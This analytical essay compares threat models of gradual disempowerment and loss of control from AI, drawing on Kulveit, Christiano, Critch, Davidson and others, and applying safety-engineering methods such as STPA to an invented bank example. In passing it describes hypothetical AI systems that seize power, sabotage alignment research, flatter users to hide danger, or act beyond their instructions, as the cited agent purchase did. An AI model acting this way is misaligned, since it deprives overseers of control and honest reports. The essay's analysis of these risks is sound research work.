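*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people largely because they depended on human participation. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and implicitly because an economy needs workers and customers and a state needs taxpayers and soldiers. The implicit influence may matter more, but it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

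In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, people would lose their wages and then their importance as customers. Companies have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. Their competitors are doing it, an AI system is much easier to copy than a skilled worker, and rules on minimum wages and income tax apply only to people. Workers may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes it even harder to do without AI.

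In a simplified model in the same paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so the initial rise could falsely reassure anyone watching wages for an early warning.

Culture is a less obvious case. Harmful ideologies have always had a limit, because they tend to disappear if they ruin the communities that believe in them. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on, an ideology could keep spreading even if its human followers died out. As an early and mostly harmless example, Kulveit and colleagues describe Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney online, and the posts became training data for later models. Other companies' models will now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

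States that get their money from oil depend less on their taxpayers, who take less part in politics. Something similar could happen if most tax revenue came from AI. AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces.

Oil states are the best evidence for the central claim, because they allow a comparison between governments that depend on their citizens to different degrees. But they still need human soldiers, so they cannot show what happens when a state needs nobody. Pensioners suggest the opposite. Most no longer work, yet many democracies treat them well, partly because they vote. If votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, losing the implicit influence would be less serious. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and soldiers whom the state needs,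 and that the vote may depend on those workers and soldiers.

Relying on the state to protect people from the economy can leave them dependent on the state instead. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income out of taxes on AI. People can then afford to live, but the state no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

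People might grow richer while losing their say over where society is going, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI systems outcompete them for resources.

### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh (2024; journal version 2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, questions the assumption that an existential catastrophe has to happen at one moment. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, for whom a catastrophe is "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in total. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that harms usually classed as ethical or social risks, none of them existential by itself, gradually weaken economic and political structures until they pass critical thresholds. A triggering event then causes an irreversible collapse. To use the hypothesis as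 a threat model, an analyst has to specify what has a threshold (perhaps trust in elections or spare hospital capacity) and how anyone would know that society was close to it.

Bales considers his polycrisis model complementary to hers. It makes three claims: AI will cause several harms (HARMS), these will make one another worse (INTERACTION), and the result will be catastrophic (CATASTROPHE). The harms include disinformation, cyberattacks, unemployment, surveillance, weapons, accidents, lower wages, and concentrated wealth and power. The division is partly a matter of convenience, since an analyst could also count each day's disinformation as a separate harm, though doing so would serve no purpose.

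An inequality expresses INTERACTION more exactly. If *H* is the amount of harm and *f*₁ to *f*ₙ are its sources, then

H(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ) ≫ H(f₁) + H(f₂) + … + H(fₙ)

where ≫ means "is much greater than". The left side is the harm when all the sources operate together, and the right side adds up what each would do alone.

The main reason is that some harms make society less able to deal with others. Inequality and unemployment can cause unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can use up the staff and money needed for the next one, as Covid did in Britain's health service. Rich people may see little reason to act if private hospitals and gated communities protect them. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

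For CATASTROPHE, Bales suggests three ways the total harm could become existential, and he calls all three speculative. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting control. Powerful groups could hand most decisions to AI systems because any group that refused would fall behind. Or AI systems could seize power more easily because society was already in disorder.

Harms can also interact in helpful ways. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, and AI might make governments more capable. Bales mentions both possibilities but sets them aside because he is looking for ways things could go badly wrong. This is a sensible way to find dangers, but it cannot establish the inequality, which depends on the helpful interactions as well as the harmful ones.

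### Assuming a future first

Nobody knows what the world will be like when AI is much more capable. Bales says an analyst can deal with this either by arguing that a certain future is plausible or by assuming it and asking what would follow. He uses the second method and calls the result a conditional threat model.

His three assumptions allow for more change than they may seem to. No single actor dominates the world, but some can be very powerful, as the United States was after the Cold War. People can keep up with the pace of change, but they may need AI tools to do so and may still suffer because they adapt too slowly. An AI chief executive may try many strategies to please the shareholders, but it will not behave like the hypothetical paperclip maximiser, which conquers the world for material to make more paperclips.

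In terms of probability, a conditional model is about P(C | A), the chance of a catastrophe *C* if the assumptions *A* hold. The chance that the assumptions hold and the catastrophe also happens is

P(A and C) = P(A) × P(C | A)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader thinks the assumptions have a 50% chance of being true and that catastrophe has a 4% chance if they are. Multiplying the two gives 2%. Another reader accepts the 4% but gives the assumptions only a 10% chance, because they expect one company to dominate the world soon. That lowers the result to 0.4%.

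The assumptions describe only the starting point. Bales at first rules out any one actor having extreme power, but later lets one gain it. He explains that he is doing this, so it is not a contradiction. But he gives no dates for the change, so a reader who wanted to check the model would not know when to start looking.

The other accounts are also conditional, though less openly. Christiano describes what happens if researchers fail to make AI systems try to do what people intend, and if progress is slow enough for many institutions to adopt AI. Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost every role. Critch's argument depends on governments and banks eventually falling behind the companies, and he says it does not matter how or when. A sceptic is most likely to reject this last condition, since a regulator who keeps up would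 stop the scenario.

### What the accounts specify

The table below compares the accounts on the same questions, leaving out the attacker. In the last column, the signs for Kulveit and colleagues come from measures they propose, and the other entries are inferences from the mechanisms.

| Account | Deployer | Decision domain | What people lose | Which correction fails, and why | What would count against it |
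|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, part I | Companies, investors, police forces and legislatures | Profit-making, investment, policing and lawmaking | Influence over where society is going | Better measures and bans, because the repair work becomes too complex for people | Institutions go on repairing their measures as their systems grow more complex |
| Christiano, part II | Businesses, police forces, government departments and armed forces | Commercial services, policy advice, law enforcement and military operations | All control, probably after a breakdown | Tests for influence-seeking, because the systems learn to pass them | Training reliably removes influence-seeking behaviour |
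| Critch | Companies in materials, real estate, construction, utilities and manufacturing | Management, engineering and negotiation | Control of production, then the means of survival | Audits, because there is no paper trail; antitrust cases, because goods are cheap; strict national rules, because other countries relax theirs | Companies that keep human managers stay competitive, or regulators keep up |
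| Kulveit and colleagues | Companies, states, and people who use AI for company or entertainment | Hiring, investment, culture, policing, lawmaking and court decisions | Influence over economy, culture and state, and possibly survival | Votes, strikes and protests, because institutions no longer need people | People still make most major corporate decisions and can still understand the law, and voting still changes policy |
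| Bales | Criminals, companies, governments and other powerful groups | Many, including trading and economic policy | Humanity's long-term potential | Government action, because of unrest, exhaustion, indifferent elites and disinformation | The harms stay separate, or AI strengthens governments more than it weakens them |

Critics who call these accounts vague overlook much of their detail. The accounts describe classes of institution, the incentives that drive them, and the reasons corrections would fail, although critics dispute whether the people in charge would be so helpless. Critch, the most specific about corrections, identifies a legal standard that would protect the companies, so a legislator who took the story seriously would know which law to reconsider.

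The deployers are still only types of organisation. Christiano's reason is that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely", and Critch argues that it doesn't matter which company takes which step. But Critch's argument applies only to the identity of the companies. In every version of the story, somebody buys the software, somebody sits on the board, and some official is responsible for the audit, and each position comes with certain powers, whoever holds it. A writer can leave the company unnamed and still state who could have stopped the process at each step and what prevented them.

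The last column is the hardest to use because most of its entries are too broad to settle anything within a few years. A narrower claim is easier to check. Suppose one of Christiano's police forces lets an AI system decide which complaints its officers investigate, and complaints then fall. If a survey independent of the police finds that residents suffer as much crime and mistreatment as before, the force is no longer measuring what it meant to measure. If the survey results and complaint figures both improve for years, even as the system takes over more decisions, that is evidence against Christiano's story, at least for that force. The survey has to be independent because, on Christiano's account, the police would eventually learn to improve its results too.

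## The hazard-analysis view: name who is in control and how correction fails

A safety engineer would treat the independent survey of residents as a form of feedback, then find out who reads the results and what they can do about them. The force has a way to correct itself if the results go to a police chief who can take the complaints system out of use, but it has only a record of the damage if no one acts on them.

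Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have decades of practice analyzing accidents, mostly ones that nobody intended. They describe an accident by stating who or what was controlling the process, what information reached them, and which safeguards should have stopped the harm. A writer can describe gradual failure the same way, without a malicious actor but with the detail that security engineers want.

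The five-part scenario that Touzet and colleagues ask for, running from an initiating hazard to a final harm, comes from this tradition. The initiating hazard can be a thief or a badly chosen target. The scenario must also show where safeguards succeed or fail. This is hardest to do for gradual failures, because people have years to stop the harm and the writer has to explain why they didn't.

### A bank that turns away good customers

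In an invented example small enough to analyse completely, a bank lends to small businesses and uses a model to predict which applicants will repay. Loan officers see the model's score and may override it. A risk committee sets the cut-off score and can suspend the model. A regulator inspects the bank and can order it to change its lending.

The bank used to accept 600 of every 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 defaulted, a rate of 5%. After its engineers retrain the model to bring defaults down, it accepts 400, of whom 12 default, a rate of 3%. The committee is pleased. It sees that approvals have fallen, but because the economy is weak, it assumes that applicants have become riskier.

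Of the 200 businesses the bank no longer accepts, only 18 would have defaulted, and the other 182 would have repaid. Nobody at the bank can see this, because a business that never gets a loan has no chance to repay it.

### Trees and bow-ties

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes, much as Schneier's attack trees work backwards from an attacker's goal. For the bank, the accident could be "the bank turns away good borrowers for a year and nobody corrects it". Three failures have to occur together: the model scores good borrowers too low (*M*), the officers don't override it (*O*), and the committee doesn't notice (*C*). Analysts call a set of failures that is just enough to cause the accident a minimal cut set, and they look for these sets because they show where a system is weakest.

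The probability of the accident is

P(accident) = P(M) × P(O | M) × P(C | M and O)

where the bar means "given". Suppose the first failure has a 10% chance of happening in any year, the officers then miss it 20% of the time, and the committee misses it 10% of the time. The result is 0.2%, or once in 500 years. But if the committee relies on the number of overrides as its warning, it will miss the problem every time the officers do. The last factor becomes 1, and the accident now happens once in 50 years.

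Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk often overlook such dependencies. The omission is especially serious for gradual failure, where many safeguards may depend on the same misleading number.

An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event, here the retraining of the model, and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. The officers may override the new scores. If they don't, the committee may notice, and if it doesn't, the regulator may. Each path ends in a different outcome, from a few delayed loans to a town where no shop can borrow. Analysts often use fault trees to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail.

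A bow-tie diagram joins the two around a central event, with the causes on the left and the consequences on the right. Safeguards on the left are meant to prevent the event, and those on the right to limit the damage. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the central event is that people lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Limits on the agent's computing power belong on the left, and an internationally coordinated shutdown belongs on the right.

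Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against all three techniques. They objected that analysts who use them trace accidents to failed parts and assume an identifiable trigger, which a gradual loss of control may not have. The retraining is a trigger in the bank's case, but ten small updates could do the same harm without anyone noticing them. It is also hard to say which part failed. The model lowered the default rate as its engineers intended, the officers trusted a model with a good record, and the committee read its reports.

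The objection is stronger against bow-ties than against fault trees. A bow-tie needs an event in the middle, and any date an analyst chose for a slow decline would be arbitrary. A fault tree can have a lasting condition at the top and human mistakes among its causes. The one Touzet and colleagues sketch for a disinformation campaign includes people failing to detect faked media.

### Accidents as a problem of control

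System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is an alternative that doesn't require a broken part. Its manual is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). According to the slides in *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020), people using STPA treat safety as a control problem and look for harm from flawed assumptions, missing requirements and interactions between systems, as well as from human error and faulty software. "Control" here means steering, and a controller is any person, committee or program that can change what something else does.

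The analysis has four steps, beginning with losses, the outcomes that the people with a stake in the system refuse to accept. In the bank's case, they have to decide whose losses count. Of the 200 rejected businesses, 9% would have defaulted, so if the bank makes money only when fewer than 8% default, rejecting them saves its shareholders money. But it also denies loans to the 182 that would have repaid. Suppose the analysis includes their losses too.

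Next come the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One such state is that the bank turns away businesses that would repay, and nobody with authority knows how many. The analyst then turns each hazard around to get requirements at three levels:

- The bank must know how many good borrowers it turns away, and keep the number below an agreed limit.
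- If the number exceeds the limit, the bank must find out and change the cut-off.
- If businesses have already suffered, the bank must reopen their applications.

The second and third requirements are about correction. A writer who has got this far has already said what going back would involve.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who can act on what and what information comes back.

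| Controller | What it can do | Feedback it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Order the bank to change its lending | A yearly return on the bank's losses |
| Risk committee | Set the cut-off score or suspend the model | Monthly figures for approvals, defaults and overrides |
| Loan officers | Accept an applicant despite a low score | The application, the score, and complaints from rejected customers |
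| Credit model | Accept or reject applicants by the cut-off | Repayments on the loans that the bank made |

The table shows a gap before anything has gone wrong. Only the loan officers hear from rejected customers, and they can pass on what they hear only by overriding the model. A monthly summary of complaints would be an easy improvement.

Every controller also has a process model, which is its picture of what it controls. The committee believes that the credit model has got better at choosing borrowers while the applicants have got worse. Many accidents begin when a controller acts sensibly on a wrong picture.

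The third step is to find unsafe control actions. An action is unsafe only in some circumstances, and there are four types. Here they are for one action, the committee's power to suspend the model:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act | The committee leaves the model running while it rejects good borrowers |
| The controller acts when it shouldn't | The committee suspends a sound model after one embarrassing default, and the officers lend less well without it |
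| The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The committee suspends the model after two years, when many of the rejected businesses have closed |
| The controller stops too soon or goes on too long | The committee lifts the suspension after one good quarter, before anyone has found the fault |

A gradual failure story usually covers only the first type, with a phrase such as "nobody corrected it". Late and abandoned corrections need different safeguards, such as a deadline for the committee's decision or a test the model must pass before the bank uses it again.

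In the last step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action could come about or how a correct one could fail. Carlucci and colleagues follow a version of the method in which the analyst looks for trouble at four points in the loop. For the bank, the results might be these:

1. The committee has the right information and makes the wrong decision. Its members learn that good customers are leaving, but their bonuses depend on the default rate.
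2. The information is wrong or late. The committee sees defaults among the businesses that got loans and takes the figure as a measure of how well the bank lends.
3. The committee makes the right decision and it has no effect at the branches. They go on using scores saved in their own files.
4. The branches obey and the lending doesn't improve. The officers haven't judged an application by themselves for five years, so they turn away the same businesses as the model did.

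These scenarios have different remedies. A new bonus scheme would help with the first but not the second. For the second, the bank could lend to 20 of the 200 rejected businesses, chosen at random, and expect about 18 to repay. The fourth scenario shows one way an institution could come to depend on AI too heavily to go back. The bank loses its officers' skill, which it could preserve by having them judge some applications each week without seeing the score.

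### Drift without a villain

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, described how an organisation can become unsafe without a decision that can be dated, such as the one to retrain the model. He was dissatisfied with the usual approach to accidents, in which different disciplines separately studied lawmakers, regulators, managers, staff and the work itself, and described people's behaviour as sequences of tasks and errors.

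People never follow rules to the letter, so an investigator who compares what they did with the rulebook will find errors after any accident, and would probably find just as many at a plant that had never had one. Rasmussen therefore thought "human error" was largely a product of choosing the rulebook as the standard. Instead, he wanted researchers to study what shapes behaviour, including the constraints people work under and the boundaries of acceptable performance.

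On his account, an organisation under pressure tends to migrate towards the boundary of safe operation. At the bank, loan officers might start to skim the files because they rarely disagree with the model. Their manager sees that they have time to spare and gives them more applications. After three good years, the committee meets every quarter instead of every month. Each change saves money and does no harm at the time. But because the officers and the committee each think the other is watching the model, they miss an error in the fifth year that somebody would have caught in the first.

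This resembles Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, because replacing the manager would make little difference. Rasmussen's boundary also gives the bank something to monitor. In another paper, *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, Rasmussen argues that competition forces managers to keep adapting, so they need visible indicators of where safe conditions end. The bank could track the share of files that officers read in full, or how often they override the model.

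People often discover the boundary in a drift account only by crossing it. This weakens the account, because an investigator can then describe almost any accident as the end of a long drift, just as another can blame almost any accident on human error. To make a prediction, the writer has to say in advance where the boundary lies. For example, the writer could predict that if officers read fewer than one file in five, they will not notice when the model starts rejecting a third more of the applicants they used to accept. The bank could test this by secretly changing some scores.

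### An AI company as the system

Carlucci and colleagues applied these ideas to a generic company that develops advanced AI and uses its own AI agent to write software. They reconstructed the company from published safety policies, risk reports and laws. One of their three methods was STPA. In another, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis, they read the published policies as a design and looked for missing controllers and feedback. The third, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is closest to Rasmussen, because its users look for how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed.

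The STPA control structure includes a safety and security team, a software engineer and the AI agent. Between them, they can take seven kinds of action, such as shutting down a running copy of the agent or changing its permissions. The analysis lists six losses and eight hazards. One hazard is that people and systems have come to depend on the agent's deployment in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version. Christiano describes a larger version of this hazard, in which institutions cannot go back, but the company's engineers could check for the hazard in their own system by trying a shutdown.

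A language model generated about 250 loss scenarios for the unsafe actions. The researchers checked these scenarios and found them far too specific to work with, so they had a second copy of the model group them into about 30 types, though their final table lists 35. In 19 of the 35, a controller takes the wrong action because of bad judgement or bad information. In the other 16, the right action fails to arrive or to work. These counts don't show how often each type of failure would happen. The researchers regard the types as candidates, because a language model may favour some scenarios and miss others.

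In one type, a controller gets accurate feedback about the wrong property, one related to the property that matters. The bank has this problem. An analyst who has found it at an AI company knows to look for it at a bank, which is a good reason to prefer 35 types to 250 separate stories.

But the types don't meet Kaplan and Garrick's standard for a risk analysis, because members of a type share a cause but may differ enormously in damage. Carlucci and colleagues decline to estimate how likely or severe anything on the list would be. They say companies don't publish the operational data needed, and estimates without it would only look quantitative. Quantitative modelling would also need past catastrophes to learn from and a standard way to divide loss of control into steps, and neither exists.

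### How much harm, and how hard to stop

The phrase "loss of control" can refer to anything from a chatbot that ignores an instruction to human extinction. At Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these cases in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They distinguish three degrees:

- Deviation is a small harm that people can easily contain. In one case, an OpenAI agent bought something after a user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
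- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The line between the first two is about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This figure comes from a US government threshold for cyberattacks of national importance, adjusted for inflation.

They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost of the outcome. Eight of the 12 were bounded. The other four were strict, and all of them ended in human extinction, an outcome whose cost the researchers note is unusually easy to estimate.

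"Concrete" here describes how a scenario ends. The researchers had already filtered scenarios for causal detail, but a scenario could pass that filter with an abstract argument, and neither filter required the writer to identify a safeguard that failed. A scenario could therefore be one of the 12 and still fall short of what Touzet and colleagues ask for.

The degrees also fit gradual failure badly. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment because of its uncertain nature, although they warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem" with no clear moment when it happened. Their degrees depend on severity and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but they used the same cost estimate for both, so both axes of their graph show the same measurement. In a gradual failure, severity and persistence may be very different. One bank's refusals would cost far less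 than $1.4 billion a year, yet they could be very hard to reverse once the officers had lost their skill. A thousand banks might together pass the threshold without any event to classify.

The other half of the *Playbook* is more useful to a deployer. Researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, and at what level. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend starting with three things that people can already decide:

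- The deployment context is the system's task together with its setting. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army choose targets.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as a connection to the internet.
- Permissions are what the system has authorisation to do with them.

The context of the bank's model is lending to small businesses. Its affordances include the software that sends rejection letters, but it may not have permission to send one until an officer has signed. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the affordances and permissions it needs for its task, and they expect economic pressure to make this harder as systems improve.

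Formal permissions can mislead, though. If the officers sign every letter without reading it, the model has as much power over the bank's lending as if it sent the letters itself. A description of the bank's safeguards should therefore include how often officers refuse to sign.

### A pathway for gradual loss of control

Chin is one of the few writers to have drawn a causal pathway for a gradual case. In it, the hazard is AI systems with general capabilities, the event is that AI displaces human labour, and the consequence is that humans lose autonomy. A flowchart based on a scenario of gradual disempowerment shows the steps in between: capable AI comes into wide use, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. The table compares Chin's description with the bank's story.

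| Requirement | The bank | Chin's pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating hazard | A model that engineers have retrained to reduce defaults | AI systems with general capabilities |
| Conditions that already hold | Officers seldom override the model, and nobody tracks rejected applicants | AI is good enough at many tasks for people to want it everywhere |
| Intermediate events in order | More rejections, a lower default rate, a satisfied committee | Wide use, then the loss of jobs |
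| Where safeguards succeed or fail | Overrides, the committee's review and the regulator's inspection all miss the rejected borrowers | Chin suggests managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, but doesn't explain why existing safeguards would fail |
| Final harm | 182 good borrowers in every 1,000 applicants go without loans | Loss of autonomy, through being unable to afford necessities |

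Chin's pathway clearly meets the first and third requirements. Most people want the hazard, so Chin expects little to come of trying to remove it and puts most of the safeguards later in the chain. That makes the fourth requirement the important one. Many countries already have unemployment benefits and pensions to keep people who lose their jobs from going hungry. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such protection might fail because a state funded by AI would no longer depend on its citizens. A pathway that omits this reason looks easier to block than they believe.

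The final harm also combines two harms that Kulveit and colleagues distinguish, relative and absolute disempowerment. A guaranteed income would prevent the hunger but might do nothing about the loss of autonomy.

Chin's precedent is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered in less than half an hour, briefly erasing almost $1 trillion. Investigators traced it to one very large sell order, followed by selling by high-frequency trading algorithms. Traders had taken years to adopt such algorithms, so the crash is good evidence that slow adoption can make a sudden failure possible. It is weak evidence for a decline with no trigger and no recovery, since the market had both. Chin acknowledges that nobody lost their autonomy in the crash and presents the pathway as one possible scenario among others.

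### Who draws the diagram

All of these methods depend on the analyst's choices. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts working from the same documents would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which are meant to let others check the analyst's judgements. In the bank example, a critic could point out that the control structure leaves out rival lenders. If rejected businesses can easily borrow elsewhere, much of the harm disappears.

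The boundary around the system matters even more. In STPA, it usually encloses whatever the stakeholders can influence. Carlucci and colleagues drew theirs around the company and defined losses from the point of view of its developers and executives, so the list includes revenue and reputation as well as human control of the company's own software. They recognise that this seems to understate the stakes for society, but they argue that mixing the company and societal levels would make the analysis too diffuse to produce requirements anyone could act on.

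There is no agreed control structure for a whole society. Rasmussen's levels, from lawmakers down to the work itself, provide a rough one for one regulated industry in one country. They can describe the bank, and probably the benefits agency from the earlier example. They are less help with culture, which has no controller, or with competition between countries, which has no lawmaker at the top.

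*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in a way that doesn't depend on a designed system. Someone is in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. Control is therefore always relative to somebody and to a level of goal. The bank's committee can be fully in control of its default rate while the town's shopkeepers have lost control of whether they can borrow. This definition helps a writer avoid saying that "humanity" loses control when some people are losing it and others are gaining it. But it doesn't settle whose goals belong at the top of the diagram, which is a political question.

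An incomplete diagram can still be informative. When Carlucci and colleagues found that the published policies gave nobody responsibility for an action, they wrote "absent" in that place and treated the gap as a finding. The same approach would work for Critch's story, in which countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies. The diagram would show each country's regulator, with its powers and source of information. Above the regulators would be a place for whoever could stop all the countries at once from loosening their rules, and it would be marked "absent". A reader who disagreed could name a treaty or an institution that belongs there.

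## Would the people in charge notice and correct in time?

When an account says that nobody could stop a harm, a reader can ask about particular people. The AI researcher Tom Davidson did this in rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, asking how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the leading AI companies would lose their power. They have formal authority and could get the best AI advice, and there are few enough of them to make a deal. Davidson found no concrete answer in the paper.

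He accepts much of its argument about ordinary citizens. A state that no longer needs people's work has less reason to look after them, and he considers that a real risk. But he calls the result a concentration of power, in which a few people gain what the rest lose, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think humanity as a whole could lose its influence.

### Owners, customers and leaders

Davidson first considers who would receive income once AI does all the work. People would earn no wages, but some would still own companies, land and computers. If AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to these owners. If the systems do earn wages, competition should push those wages down to about the cost of running a system, because companies can quickly build more computers. If wages somehow stayed high, governments could tax away more than half and give the money to people.

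Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. After full automation it produces 300, and running the AI systems costs 100, so the owners receive 200. Total human income has doubled, but nobody earns a wage, so workers who owned nothing now have no income.

Davidson argues that even if AI makes most of what people watch and read, people with money will still choose what to buy. He says people exploited by AI products would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive.

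For politics to lead to disaster, a few dozen people in a few countries and companies would have to compete so hard that they ruined themselves, and Davidson doubts they would. They deal with one another repeatedly, so each can punish a broken promise, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. If researchers had also solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), each leader could have a truthful and very capable AI adviser to warn of the coming disaster.

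He adds that slow harms leave time to respond. A coup may be over before anyone can resist it, but people can study a gradual decline while it happens, using much better AI tools than they have now. Everyone also has more reason to stop the decline as it gets worse. He therefore thinks much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

Davidson also argues that letting AI systems make decisions isn't harmful in itself. If they are wiser than people and share their goals, refusing to let them decide could be a mistake. The gradual story also requires systems that are misaligned enough to do damage but not enough to seize power, and he suspects this state wouldn't last. Millions of AI systems could meanwhile research alignment for years. They would probably make progress if they were honest. If they sabotaged the work, the danger would instead be an ordinary AI takeover.

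Davidson guesses that a future in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

### The version he found harder to dismiss

Davidson then tried to write the best version of the story he had criticised, and found it more convincing than he had expected. His version has more actors and describes them more specifically. In it, about 20 companies develop the most advanced AI. They are spread across several rival blocs, such as the United States, China, the EU and the Middle East, and hundreds of other firms adapt their models for particular customers. The AI systems don't seek power, but they are mildly misaligned, so they spend part of their effort on things that people don't value.

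1. Anyone who uses these systems gets ahead of anyone who doesn't, even though much of what the systems produce is worthless to people.
2. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Some decide that AI systems deserve to pursue their own goals, and others stop caring what happens in 20 years' time.
3. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the danger. Companies stop selling systems that tell the truth about it, because those make the companies look bad.
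4. The people who still want the truth start fewer AI companies and use less AI, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks.
5. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use systems that return a tiny part of what they produce and keep more than 99% for their own purposes.

This version also explains why leaders don't make a deal. There are now hundreds of them, and they aren't going to die, so the personal stakes are lower. They can't check one another's promises. To verify that another country's system was trustworthy, one country's AI would have to inspect its training data. The second country wouldn't allow this, because it can't verify the inspector either.

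Davidson considers this a coherent threat model, though he still thinks changes this big are unlikely. Large cultural shifts often happen because older generations die, and he expects people in this future to live very long lives. He also considered a version in which alignment is solved, but companies that could build truthful AI choose not to and then believe their own assurances. He found this version weaker because customers can check many of an AI system's answers and a company's own staff would want the truth.

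His original objection assumed that leaders would have truthful advisers. He could no longer take that for granted once the more detailed account included companies with a commercial reason not to sell truthful advice.

### Passing the problem along

Kulveit has noticed that people often answer a concern about one institution by relying on another, which he compares to a shell game. If he says AI will make workers unnecessary, they reply that the state will redistribute the money. If he says a state that doesn't need its citizens may neglect them, they point to democracy and culture. If he says culture may drift once AI produces most of it, they suggest an economic or political remedy.

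Each reply is reasonable by itself. He objects that all three institutions serve people partly because they need people, so all three weaken together when that need declines. Like the bank's loan officers and risk committee, they can fail for the same reason, and so protect people much less than three independent safeguards would.

This is a good argument against treating redistribution as a complete answer. The owners Davidson describes also depend on institutions, because their shares have value only while courts and police enforce their claims. But a state run by owners has every reason to enforce their property rights. For owners, these institutions support each other, while people without property depend on the goodwill of whoever runs them.

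Critics can also accuse Kulveit and colleagues of playing a shell game, defending each part of their argument by pointing to another. Kulveit and colleagues can say that people stop influencing culture because they have lost their economic power, and that owners don't use their wealth to stop the process because culture has changed what the owners want. Davidson complains that the paper's argument about culture relies on its argument about the economy, which he had already rejected. A fair test is to choose one institution, hold the others fixed for a while, and ask how much it would weaken just from depending less on people.

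Kulveit also replies that people who expect future AI to solve the problem tend to imagine an AI that represents them personally, whereas a powerful company or a government will probably have built the one they use. By the time very capable AI exists, Kulveit argues, weaker systems will already have changed those institutions' goals. This argument is strong when applied to ordinary citizens but weaker when applied to Davidson's examples, because a head of government or an AI company has much more say over what the system is for.

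### Strikes, riots and different governments

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička focuses more on the public than on leaders. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In their accounts, lost jobs weaken politics, and weak politics leads to more lost jobs, but lost jobs can also lead people to protest.

Jedlička expects some people to depend on AI companies for their living and defend them, and others to lose their jobs or autonomy and organise against them. His historical examples include the Luddites, textile workers who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830–1834, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. More recently, the Writers Guild of America went on strike for rules on the use of AI.

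People also respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widespread belief that AI is about to take over could instead set off a political upheaval that delays or prevents a takeover. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a social singularity, by analogy with the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress abruptly transforms the world.

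Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss, but Jedlička thinks it more likely that some countries will take a different path. The EU has stronger protections for workers, China's Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures.

The omission is real, but it doesn't make gradual failure as improbable as Jedlička suggests. "People lose influence" covers futures in which they protest and fail, as well as those in which they never try. The Luddites and the Swing rioters resisted, but by his own account the direct effects were often short-lived. He also concedes that a government may emerge stronger after suppressing a revolt, and that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky.

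Naming the people who would resist shows what their success depends on. A writers' strike costs a studio money because the studio needs scripts. If AI can write them well enough, the strikers lose their bargaining power, as Kulveit and colleagues predict. They might still vote, sue or sabotage machines, but a critic whose argument relies on resistance should specify which of these would work once employers no longer needed them.

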